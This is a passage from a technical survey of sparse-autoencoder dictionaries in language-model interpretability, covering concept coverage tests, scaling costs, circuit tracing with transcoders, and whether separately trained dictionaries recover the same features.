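A concept can fail the test even though the dictionary has a feature for it. The test includes only five of the features active on a token, and as many as 300 are active on average. Templeton and colleagues note elsewhere that the most active features often respond to syntax, punctuation or other details. In another experiment, they asked Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the largest effect on the answer, but they ranked 97th and 70th by activation over the whole prompt.

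The judge also sees only a description of the feature, so a precise feature with a vague description fails. In the paper's example of a borderline case, "mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count as a feature for Feynman, while "mentions of mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just barely count. Sonnet writes these descriptions, so its wording can determine whether a feature counts. The team says most cases were much clearer.

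Other errors make coverage look too high. A feature passes even if it singles out only part of a concept, and the test doesn't check whether it fires on other mentions of that concept. Templeton and colleagues say they had trouble measuring this, partly because it is hard to generate an unbiased set of texts about a concept. They did check the Golden Gate Bridge feature on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, and it was the most active feature on average in every one.

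*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a set of 20 tasks for AI agents that search dictionaries, offers one way to check a single feature more fully. It tests a proposed feature on texts that express the concept, unrelated texts, and texts easily mistaken for expressing it. For Portuguese, the last group discusses the language in English, which should activate a feature for the topic but not one for Portuguese text.

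Single words are also the easiest concepts to cover. Even the dictionary for the one-layer model with scrambled weights had features for them. A feature that only detects the word "lithium" would pass the coverage test for lithium, regardless of what else the model represents about the metal. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to more than words, since it also fires on pictures of the bridge. The paper doesn't report how many of the elements and vegetables have features that respond to more than the word.

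Abstract concepts are harder to test because nobody can count them by searching for a name. A text can be about deception without using the word. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a philosophical paper on such methods, points out that some features may correspond to propositions rather than concepts. Knowing that Camden is a borough of London is different from having the concept of Camden, and a list of place names tests only for the concept.

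### When several features share a concept

The reconstruction may still represent boroughs that have no feature of their own, since several broader features can together specify a place. Two studies of other kinds of model measured representation by combined features separately from coverage by single features.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) uses models trained on board games, where the correct description of every position is known. It scores a dictionary on whether single features match known properties of the board, and on how well the features together can be used to reconstruct the whole board. A good dictionary should do well on both. One that does well only on reconstruction contains the information, but not in single features that match the properties a person would look for.

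*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used photographs of birds that people had labelled with attributes such as the colour of the underparts. The researchers trained four designs of autoencoder on activations from DINOv2, the vision model described earlier. With all four, a group of features matched an attribute better than the best single feature did, and the single-feature scores stayed low at every dictionary size. Some improvement from grouping was likely, because a group has more ways to fit an attribute, but the low single-feature scores are still a reason to doubt that a dictionary will have one entry per concept.

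The same study has a visual counterpart to the rare elements. Very few of the birds have purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for that attribute showed them, which the researchers attributed to rarity. But larger dictionaries did not always help. For one of the four designs, the match with the bird attributes was best at 512 features and got worse beyond that. Anthropic's rule is only that more features reach rarer concepts. It doesn't imply that a larger dictionary will keep a clean feature for every concept that a smaller one had. In Sonnet, for example, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became eleven narrower ones in the largest.

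### Later tests of coverage

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Anthropic's test on another language model in 2025 or 2026. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) is the closest work, but it used two embedding models. These convert a whole text into one vector, mainly so that a search engine can compare texts.

Peng and colleagues assume that each vector is a sum of a few basic features drawn from a very long list. They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small for the whole list will recover the most prevalent features first, and that a larger one will recover more of the list in roughly that order. These conditions include that a suitable number of features are active at once and that no two features always occur together, since no method could tell such a pair apart.

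In a simplified calculation, leaving out a feature that appears with frequency p and strength a adds about p × a² to the average squared error. A feature of strength 1 adds 0.000001 if it appears once in a million inputs, and a thousandth of that if it appears once in a billion. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, the autoencoder reduces the error more by including the more common one. The once-in-a-billion feature would matter about as much as the other if it were 32 times as strong. Anthropic's rule uses frequency alone, and differences in strength may be one reason why coverage rises gradually around the threshold instead of jumping from 0% to 100%.

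To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features and looked for features matching three hierarchies: geography, biological species and word prefixes. At every level of each hierarchy, one of the two largest dictionaries gave the best recovery. This supports the idea that bigger dictionaries cover more, and extends it to models from other companies.

In some cases, however, features for general categories became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then returned at larger sizes. A mid-sized dictionary could therefore lack a general concept that smaller and larger ones have. Anthropic's lists consist mostly of specific things, so they were unlikely to reveal such gaps.

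### What to compare a coverage score with

A figure such as 60% is easier to interpret alongside a baseline, meaning the score of something other than a trained dictionary. Templeton and colleagues give no baseline for the boroughs, and two later studies that included a baseline found surprising results.

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests dictionaries for AlphaEarth, a model whose vectors describe places on the Earth's surface, against 159 reference classes. A feature covers a class if its activation separates examples of the class from other places with a score of at least 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The dictionaries covered between 111 and 146 of the classes. Two methods that don't require training a dictionary did better on this test. The coordinates of the original vectors covered 151 classes, and principal component analysis, a much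 older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, covered 153.

The same study rejects a related score that also accounts for how many groups of concepts each feature matches. That score rose from 16.3 to 133.4 when the researchers enlarged a random, untrained dictionary from 64 features to 1,024. With more features, one is more likely to match a class by accident.

In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), random dictionaries scored higher than trained ones on a geometric measure of coverage, which gives higher scores to directions that are spread widely. The random directions were typically at right angles to each other, while the trained ones were slightly closer together because they had grouped around real concepts.

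Anthropic's test is much harder to pass by accident than either of these, because a person has to agree that a written description singles out the concept. Random directions in Sonnet's residual stream would rarely get such a description, though this prediction is easy to check. The rate of accidental matches matters most when comparing dictionaries, because the largest one has 11 times as many chances to produce them.

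The choice of list matters as much as the baseline. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models with them, takes its concepts from the labels of existing dictionaries. This suits its purpose, but the benchmark can't reveal missing concepts, because every concept on the list already has a feature. *VASAE* (2026) avoids selecting concepts by using the model's entire vocabulary as the list, and defines coverage as the fraction of tokens with at least one feature pointing in nearly the same direction. This list includes every token, but many tokens are fragments of words, and most concepts take more than one token to name.

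*SynthSAEBench* (2026) has the most control over its list of features, because the researchers generate the activations artificially and know every feature they put in. By default, the feature frequencies follow a version of Zipf's law, with a few common features and many rare ones, because concepts in natural data follow a similar pattern. This choice affects training, since very rare features are hard for an autoencoder to learn and very common ones dominate its loss. Researchers can calculate exactly what share of the features a dictionary has found, but only for the synthetic model that generated the data.

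### The cost of finding everything

Templeton and colleagues do not think they found "anywhere near" all the features in Sonnet, even in the one layer they studied. They have no estimate of the total and say they would not know how to tell when they had reached it. They guess that they are "orders of magnitude short". Anthropic also described the features in its public announcement as a small subset of the concepts the model had learned.

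The frequency rule gives a rough idea of how much computation a larger dictionary would need. The computation needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues suggest that if an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the amount of training text must grow in proportion to the number of features, so the computation grows with the square of that number. Going from 12 million live features to a billion would multiply the computation by about 83², or nearly 7,000. This assumes that the share of dead features stays the same, although it rose from 2% to 65% over the three dictionaries. If it stayed at 65%, a dictionary would need almost three billion entries to have a billion live features.

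The team expects that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computation than training Sonnet did, and says the field needs far more efficient methods. It suggests an autoencoder that needs less computation because it uses only some of its parts on each input. It also suggests learning rare features from fewer examples, perhaps by using information about how each activation affects the model's output.

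More computation would not fix a poor choice of training text. The autoencoders' training data contained no images and none of the conversations between a user and an assistant that Anthropic had used to fine-tune Sonnet. Some features responded to images and conversations anyway. But if the frequency rule holds, a concept's chance of getting a feature depends on how often it appears in the autoencoder's own training text, so a concept common in conversations with Sonnet but rare on web pages could easily lack one.

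This also limits what one can conclude from the features Anthropic highlighted as relevant to safety, such as those for biological weapons, backdoors in code and deception. The researchers found many of them by giving Sonnet prompts on these subjects and seeing which features fired. Such a search can show that the dictionary has a feature for biological weapons in general. If it finds none for a particular pathogen, the most likely explanation may be that the pathogen is rarely mentioned, and Sonnet could still know a great deal about it.

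## GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku: running the model on its dictionary

Running a model on its dictionary's reconstruction can reveal gaps in subjects nobody thought to list, unlike testing the dictionary against the London boroughs. The model's predictions get worse if the dictionary has missed something the model relies on. OpenAI tested a dictionary for GPT-4 this way in June 2024, a month after Anthropic published its work on Claude 3 Sonnet. In March 2025 Anthropic described dictionaries that replace all of a model's MLP layers at once, including one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a later commercial model.

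### Sixteen million features for GPT-4

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, using 40 billion tokens of text. They chose a point five-sixths of the way through the model, which they expected to contain many features without being devoted to predicting the next token.

Their autoencoder controls the number of active features with a simple rule called top-k. The encoder calculates a score for every feature, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero:

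f(x) = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

Here b is a constant vector that the decoder adds back at the end. If four features score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and k is 2, the first two keep their scores as activations and the others get zero. Training minimises only the reconstruction error. It needs no sparsity penalty, which in an ordinary sparse autoencoder pushes the surviving activations below the values that give the best reconstruction. The drawback is that every token gets exactly k features, however much there is to describe, which Gao and colleagues think is probably not ideal.

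The researchers also had to stop features from dying. A feature that never fires contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so ordinary training can't improve it. Up to 90% of features died in experiments without countermeasures. The researchers started each feature with its encoder direction equal to its decoder direction, so that it initially responded to the same pattern it wrote. They also added a second loss, which picks the dead features closest to firing and trains them to reconstruct what the live features have missed. Only 7% of the 16 million features ended up dead, by the 10-million-token standard that Templeton and colleagues had used. That leaves about 15 million live features, more than the 12 million in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which has twice as many features in total.

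The text needed to finish training grew more slowly than the dictionary, roughly as the number of features to the power of 0.65. If that trend held, going from 16 million features to a billion would take about 15 times as much text and 900 times as much computation. The trend can't hold indefinitely, because each feature would eventually have almost no examples to learn from. OpenAI thinks a full map of a frontier model may need billions or even trillions of features.

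### A tenth of the compute

When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the dictionary's reconstruction, its loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on the usual formula for behaviour recovered.

Both figures measure the same damage. The percentage is high because its baseline is a zeroed residual stream, which gives the highest score of the baselines described earlier. The compute figure compares the damaged model with working language models. Their loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small increase in loss can be equivalent to losing most of the training compute.

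An invented example shows how differently the two measures behave. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.00, zeroing the stream raises it to 12.00, and every tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 0.18:

| Loss added by the dictionary | Behaviour recovered | Equivalent share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 96.4% | 1% |
| 0.18 | 98.2% | 10% |
| 0.09 | 99.1% | 32% |
| 0.018 | 99.8% | 79% |

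I chose the numbers so that the second row matches OpenAI's result.

 

A dictionary with a score above 96% can be anywhere from nearly useless to quite good on the compute scale.

The compute figure also has weaknesses. Calculating it requires knowing how the loss of similar models falls with compute. OpenAI had smaller models built like GPT-4 for this, but outsiders don't have access to them. Two models with the same loss may also have different abilities. For example, a model running on a dictionary could keep its grammar but lose rare facts. Finally, the result covers only one point in the model and excerpts of only 64 tokens, which Gao and colleagues suspect are too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

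Neither measure shows whether anyone can understand the features. In *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI describes a feature that fires on phrases about people and things being flawed. It also acknowledges that many features fire with no clear pattern, or on text unrelated to their usual concept, and that it has no good way to check an interpretation.

On GPT-2 Small, the researchers tried a simpler version of a test that Bricken and colleagues had found too computationally demanding. The test runs the model using only the feature activations that the explanations predict. A program took up to 16 texts that activate a feature, found the shortest run of tokens that still activates it, and checked which of those tokens could be replaced. It used the results to produce a simple rule for when the feature fires. For one feature, 97% of the rule's predictions were correct, and the rule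 predicted 56% of the firings. For another, the figures were 6% and 5%. When the rules' predictions replaced the real feature activations, they explained more of the model's behaviour than pairs of adjacent tokens could. Such rules capture only very simple patterns, so the result is a low estimate of what better explanations might achieve.

### One dictionary for all the MLP layers

OpenAI's dictionary describes what GPT-4 represents at one point, but not how the model computes it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, addressed this with cross-layer transcoders. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer 5, for example, is the sum of what the features in layers 1 to 5 write to it:

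ŷ₅ = W₁→₅ a₁ + W₂→₅ a₂ + … + W₅→₅ a₅

Each a is the list of feature activations at one layer, and each W holds the directions in which those features write to layer 5. In a model with 17 MLP layers, a feature in the first layer needs 17 directions, and the average feature needs nine.

Cross-layer transcoders give a shorter explanation. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain in which one Copenhagen feature activated the next. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer that write to all the later layers.

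The team trained dictionaries of several sizes for Haiku and for a small research model with 18 layers. The largest were:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features across all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

Ameisen and colleagues use the term "replacement model" for a model that keeps its original attention layers but has every MLP output replaced with the transcoder's prediction. Running this model is a much harder test than OpenAI's, because errors from earlier layers carry into later ones, and the transcoder was not trained on inputs containing those errors.

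For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The researchers used only prompts on which the original's prediction was correct but made with less than 80% confidence, so the rate could be quite different on ordinary text. The 50% figure also can't be applied to Haiku, whose dictionary has almost twice the reconstruction error.

### Tracing a single prompt

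The replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, so it is a poor guide to why the original gave a particular answer. For individual prompts, Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a local replacement model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, explains in *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* that this version adds the reconstruction error back at each layer, so that the MLP outputs match the original's. Ameisen and colleagues also fixed the attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt.

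The local model gives exactly the same output as the original, so its behaviour recovered is 100% by construction. That score doesn't show how much of the output comes through features rather than through the added errors. To measure this, the researchers drew an attribution graph, which links the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of a link between two features is the first feature's activation multiplied by its connection to the second, much as in the work of Dunefsky and colleagues.

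They calculated two scores from each graph. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of errors. The replacement score counts only influence that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for ordinary transcoders. The gap in replacement scores is larger because losses compound along a path. If features account for 80% of the input at every step, they account for 64% after two steps and 41% after four.

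Haiku's graph for "36+59=" has three main routes. One works out the last digit, and the other two estimate the size of the sum, one more precisely than the other. Together they give 95. When the researchers reversed the activations of the features for numbers ending in 6, Haiku answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became the one that 9 + 9 would give. The same experiment on the features for 9 gave 91, although the equivalent answer, with the last digit of 6 + 6, would have been 92. The researchers could predict from the graph which part of the answer would change, but not always what it would change to.

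Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers kept only the most influential parts of each graph. This typically removed nine-tenths of the nodes and reduced the behaviour explained by 20%. They labelled the remaining features by hand, which they found more reliable than automatic labelling, and grouped those that played the same role. Some of these features were polysemantic. One in the Michael Jordan group responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

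This method uses the dictionary to explain one prompt at a time. A person describes only the few dozen or few hundred of its 30 million entries that matter for that prompt. The companion study covers nine kinds of behaviour in Haiku, which shows that the method can produce an explanation, but not how often it would do so on randomly chosen prompts. Researchers at EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and elsewhere have since replicated and extended the method in a joint project hosted by Neuronpedia.

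### What the graphs leave out

The largest omission is attention, because a graph shows what information moves from one token to another but not why the attention heads moved it. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" seemed to have almost no influence. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show. Their experiments couldn't reveal such effects either, because they held attention fixed.

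Paths in the graph also stop at reconstruction errors, because these appear as nodes with an effect but no inputs.

A graph can also produce the right output through a different mechanism from the original model's. To check for this, the researchers made the same change to the local replacement model and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better, but they were slightly worse at matching the direction of the effects and considerably worse at matching their size.

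The cross-layer design may make this problem worse. If feature A activates feature B, and B produces the answer, a cross-layer transcoder can let A write the answer directly to the later layer, making B unnecessary. The sparsity penalty rewards this change because the output is the same with fewer active features, but the explanation loses a step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true circuit is known, and offers preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. The Copenhagen example shows the same trade-off, since the shorter graph omits the mutual reinforcement that ordinary transcoders found between Copenhagen and Denmark features.

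Each graph covers one prompt. The researchers also calculated connections that hold for every prompt, but many of the strongest linked features that never fire together. They got a readable map by limiting it to features active on two-digit addition, of which the 18-layer model had 2,931.

### HeadVis and the missing attention dictionary

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for studying what circuit tracing leaves out. The tool shows where an attention head attends across a large sample of text and which dictionary features explain a particular link. The team used it to study four heads in Haiku and released a version covering every head in Gemma 3 1B.

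One attention head was already known to measure the length of a line of text. On a broad sample, it also linked the two halves of years, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. These three functions accounted for most of what the researchers saw, but even in this clear case the examples did not suggest a limit that later testing found. When the researchers tried every year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

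Another head had been described as choosing answers to multiple-choice questions. None of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions, and it seemed to do the more general job of finding relevant earlier content to repeat. The researchers think it may have a single role, but they couldn't describe that role precisely enough to test it.

A third head attended to what didn't belong. In each of 185 sentences, five cities were listed as belonging to one country, but one was foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. In one case, the head attended to the word "a" because an earlier head had copied information about Zambia there.

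HeadVis can extend a catalogue of heads because it starts from a fixed list and helps people describe each entry. It displays every head in Gemma 3 1B, but people still have to describe them. Luger and colleagues also doubt that heads are the right units to catalogue. They would prefer an equivalent of the transcoder that divides an attention layer into parts with one role each, but nobody yet knows how to build a faithful one. Existing methods give each feature a single output direction, so they split a behaviour such as copying, which can produce many different outputs, across many features.

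### Reading an activation as text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* describes activations in natural language instead of choosing a list of parts. It uses one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Both start as copies of the model under study. Before the main training, they learn from summaries of the text that produced each activation, because without this step the descriptions are nonsense. The finished systems, built for three Claude models, reproduce 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

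Anthropic used the method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language, well before the model switched to it. The researchers therefore searched for training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language, and they found some. They didn't have to guess in advance which feature to look for or rely on a dictionary containing it.

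But the descriptions can be false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to show whether an individual claim was true. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they have no such record of what the model is thinking, so they treat the descriptions as hypotheses to confirm by other means.

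This approach replaces enumeration with reading on demand. It can describe a combination of ideas that no dictionary contains, but it can't be used to count a model's features or identify which ones remain undescribed. Researchers still use dictionaries alongside it. The researchers checked the descriptions against dictionary features, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) reported work on a new "turn-averaged" kind of sparse autoencoder.

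### A list made from the vocabulary

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a list that already exists, the model's vocabulary. For every token, their "Jacobian lens" finds a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to say that token, either immediately or later. To find these directions, they measure how a small change at one layer would affect the model's final layer at the same position and all later ones. They average the result over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J, and then score every token for an activation h:

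scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores, and softmax converts those scores into probabilities. The averaging separates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to output from its effect in one particular sentence.

The highest-scoring words can reveal work that never appears in the output. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the model, the lens showed "nine" and later "seven". The results were mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers.

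Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variation in an activation. They still have a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, then swapped its choice for another inside the model. When they swapped only the part of each concept's representation that the lens directions capture, the new choice reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped only the rest, which holds about 93% of the variation, it did so in 5%. A dictionary that missed such a small part could therefore reconstruct activations well and still lose what the model needs to report its choice.

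The lens has one labelled direction for every token, so researchers don't have to enumerate or describe its entries themselves. But concepts that take several tokens to name need an extension of the method, and most of the model's representations lie outside the list. Anthropic notes that the model doesn't depend on these directions to speak fluently, use correct grammar or recall simple facts. Researchers use the lens to read chosen activations and don't catalogue the rest of the model.

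## Whether two dictionaries of one model contain the same features

Unlike a model's vocabulary, which is a fixed list, a dictionary's features come out of a training run, and a second run on the same model may produce different ones. A catalogue of features can be complete only if the model has a definite set of features to list. Researchers have tested this by changing the size of the dictionary, changing the random numbers that start its training, and training dictionaries on untrained models.

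### Larger dictionaries

As Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries grew, feature splitting turned one San Francisco feature into two and then eleven. It also produced the hundred or so features for "the" in the one-layer model. If larger dictionaries only divided broad features into narrower ones, the features would form a tree, and one could still list them all down to a chosen level of detail.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues asked whether dictionaries of any size reach a "canonical" set of features, one that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature in it is made up of others). They compared eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two of the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

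Their first method, stitching, adds a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the feature contributes information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now counts it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers used the cosine similarity between feature directions as a shortcut. In GPT-2 Small, features with a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error, so they classed these features as new.

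By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. One of them responds to "make sure", and its nearest features in the smallest dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this feature is active, the error rises by 0.59 for the smallest dictionary and by 0.29 for the second-smallest. The smallest dictionary was therefore missing information, as Templeton and colleagues had found with the chemical elements.

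Stitching also suggested that training a larger dictionary can combine features as well as split them, because some features in the larger dictionary each closely matched several in a smaller one. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one.

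The sparsity penalty is lower when the dictionary has one feature for each of the nine combinations of colour and shape. Suppose the "blue" and "square" features are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, so their total activity is 2. A single "blue square" feature pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. This reduces the penalty by 29%, although the dictionary contains no new information about the model.

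Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. This meta-dictionary had 2,304 broader directions and rebuilt each of the first autoencoder's 49,152 directions from an average of four of them. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system broke down into directions for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

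GPT-4o-mini then matched descriptions of a feature's parts to the correct feature, choosing from five options. Over 1,000 features, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The broader directions also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, and replacing the directions with those features made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

The meta-dictionary accounted for 55% of the variation in the directions, so the narrower features contain a good deal that the broader ones don't. A successful breakdown also doesn't prove that the model lacks a separate feature for Einstein, because models may represent related concepts with similar directions. A separate Einstein feature could then look like a sum of "scientist" and "German".

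The case against a natural stopping point is stronger. A larger dictionary adds both information that smaller ones missed and new combinations of their features, so no one can tell from its size whether the list is finished. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They leave open whether canonical units exist that another method could find.

### The same training from a different start

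A number called the seed determines the random values that the autoencoder's weights have at the start of training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, changing only the seed and using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

A feature's position in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs the features of two dictionaries one to one and maximizes the total similarity. They ran it once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features met both conditions, compared with 30% for a pair of 131,072-feature dictionaries for Llama 3 8B.

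When researchers trained nine dictionaries on Pythia-160M, each from a different random seed, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that keeps falling towards zero. If that curve is right, researchers could keep finding features that no earlier run had produced by training more dictionaries.

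Features found with only one seed had worse descriptions on average, but some were easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1, yet the feature matched to it in the other dictionary had a similarity of about 0.10. A clear, specific feature can therefore be missing from a dictionary by chance.

Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between dictionaries trained with the ordinary sparsity penalty than between top-k dictionaries. They cite earlier work, including *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), in which more than 90% of features for GPT-2 reappeared. Those dictionaries were smaller and used the ordinary penalty.

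Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Two of these dictionaries may therefore contain similar features partly because they started from the same values.

### How often a single feature returns

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k dictionaries of 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting values. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a feature with a similar decoder direction, using the same threshold of 0.7.

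The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Roughly half of the features were "stable", reappearing at least 95% of the time, and 8–10% were "unstable", reappearing at most 5% of the time. The paper gives two slightly different sets of figures for what looks like the same setup. These dictionaries agreed more than Paulo and Belrose's did, but Gerasimov and colleagues didn't require the encoder directions to match, and they studied the residual stream instead of an MLP layer.

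Paulo and Belrose had found that larger dictionaries agreed less, but Gerasimov and colleagues got mixed results. When they increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

Unstable features were less important on average. They fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions were more often about spelling. For example, one unstable feature responds to words that start with "wr", while a stable one responds to "no longer" and similar phrases. The researchers also removed random sets of features, taking four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features fire less often. Removing the unstable features still did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

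They also tested whether two dictionaries might cover the same plane with different features, which is possible because any two directions in a plane that aren't parallel can describe every point in it. They built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. With every seed, dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. Features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the dictionaries agreed on the plane itself much better than chance.

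The result was similar in GPT-2, where the main directions covered by one dictionary's unstable features accounted for another dictionary's unstable features about as well as for its own. The dictionaries seem to cover the same region but divide it into different features.

However, the region is large. By the researchers' measure, unstable features spread over about 60–65% as many dimensions as the residual stream has, compared with about 80% for stable ones, so two dictionaries can share the region and still differ considerably in their unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises in this way.

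### More training data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. BatchTopK is a version of top-k that fixes the average number of active features per token instead of the number on each token.

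| Training tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK | Shared features, ordinary penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens preserved Gemma's predictions nearly as well as those trained on 500 million. Two dictionaries can therefore recover a model's behaviour about equally well even if they have almost no closely matching features.

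More data clearly helped here, but the comparison probably doesn't measure the effect of the random seed. In two of the paper's three examples of matched features, the feature has the same position number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both had started from the same values. Dictionaries with different seeds might well agree less.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on more and more data will converge on the same features under certain conditions. One condition is that the training objective has only one best set of features, ignoring their order. If several sets are equally good, more data won't determine which one a dictionary learns. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that real dictionaries may have several equally good sets. When they increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell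 at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

Changing the autoencoder can remove most of the instability, but it can also make reconstruction less accurate. With the ordinary sparsity penalty and about 62 active features per token, only 0.3% of features were unstable and 81% were stable. That dictionary reproduced 83% of the variation in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89% for top-k at a similar sparsity.

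### Agreement between separately trained models

Bricken and colleagues had reported much more encouraging results in 2023. They trained a second one-layer transformer from different starting values, trained a separate dictionary on it, and looked for counterparts of the features they had studied in detail, such as those for Arabic script and DNA. The activations of these features were highly correlated with those of their counterparts.

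This is compatible with the later studies. The researchers chose features that are easy to check and trained their dictionaries with the ordinary sparsity penalty, which gives more reproducible features. They compared features by when they fire, because directions in two separately trained models have no common coordinates. Their results are good evidence that models can learn the same clear features independently, but a few selected features are weak evidence about the rest of a dictionary.

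### Dictionaries for untrained models

Features could also recur because they reflect patterns in the text, regardless of what the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues' test with shuffled weights had raised this possibility for a one-layer model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

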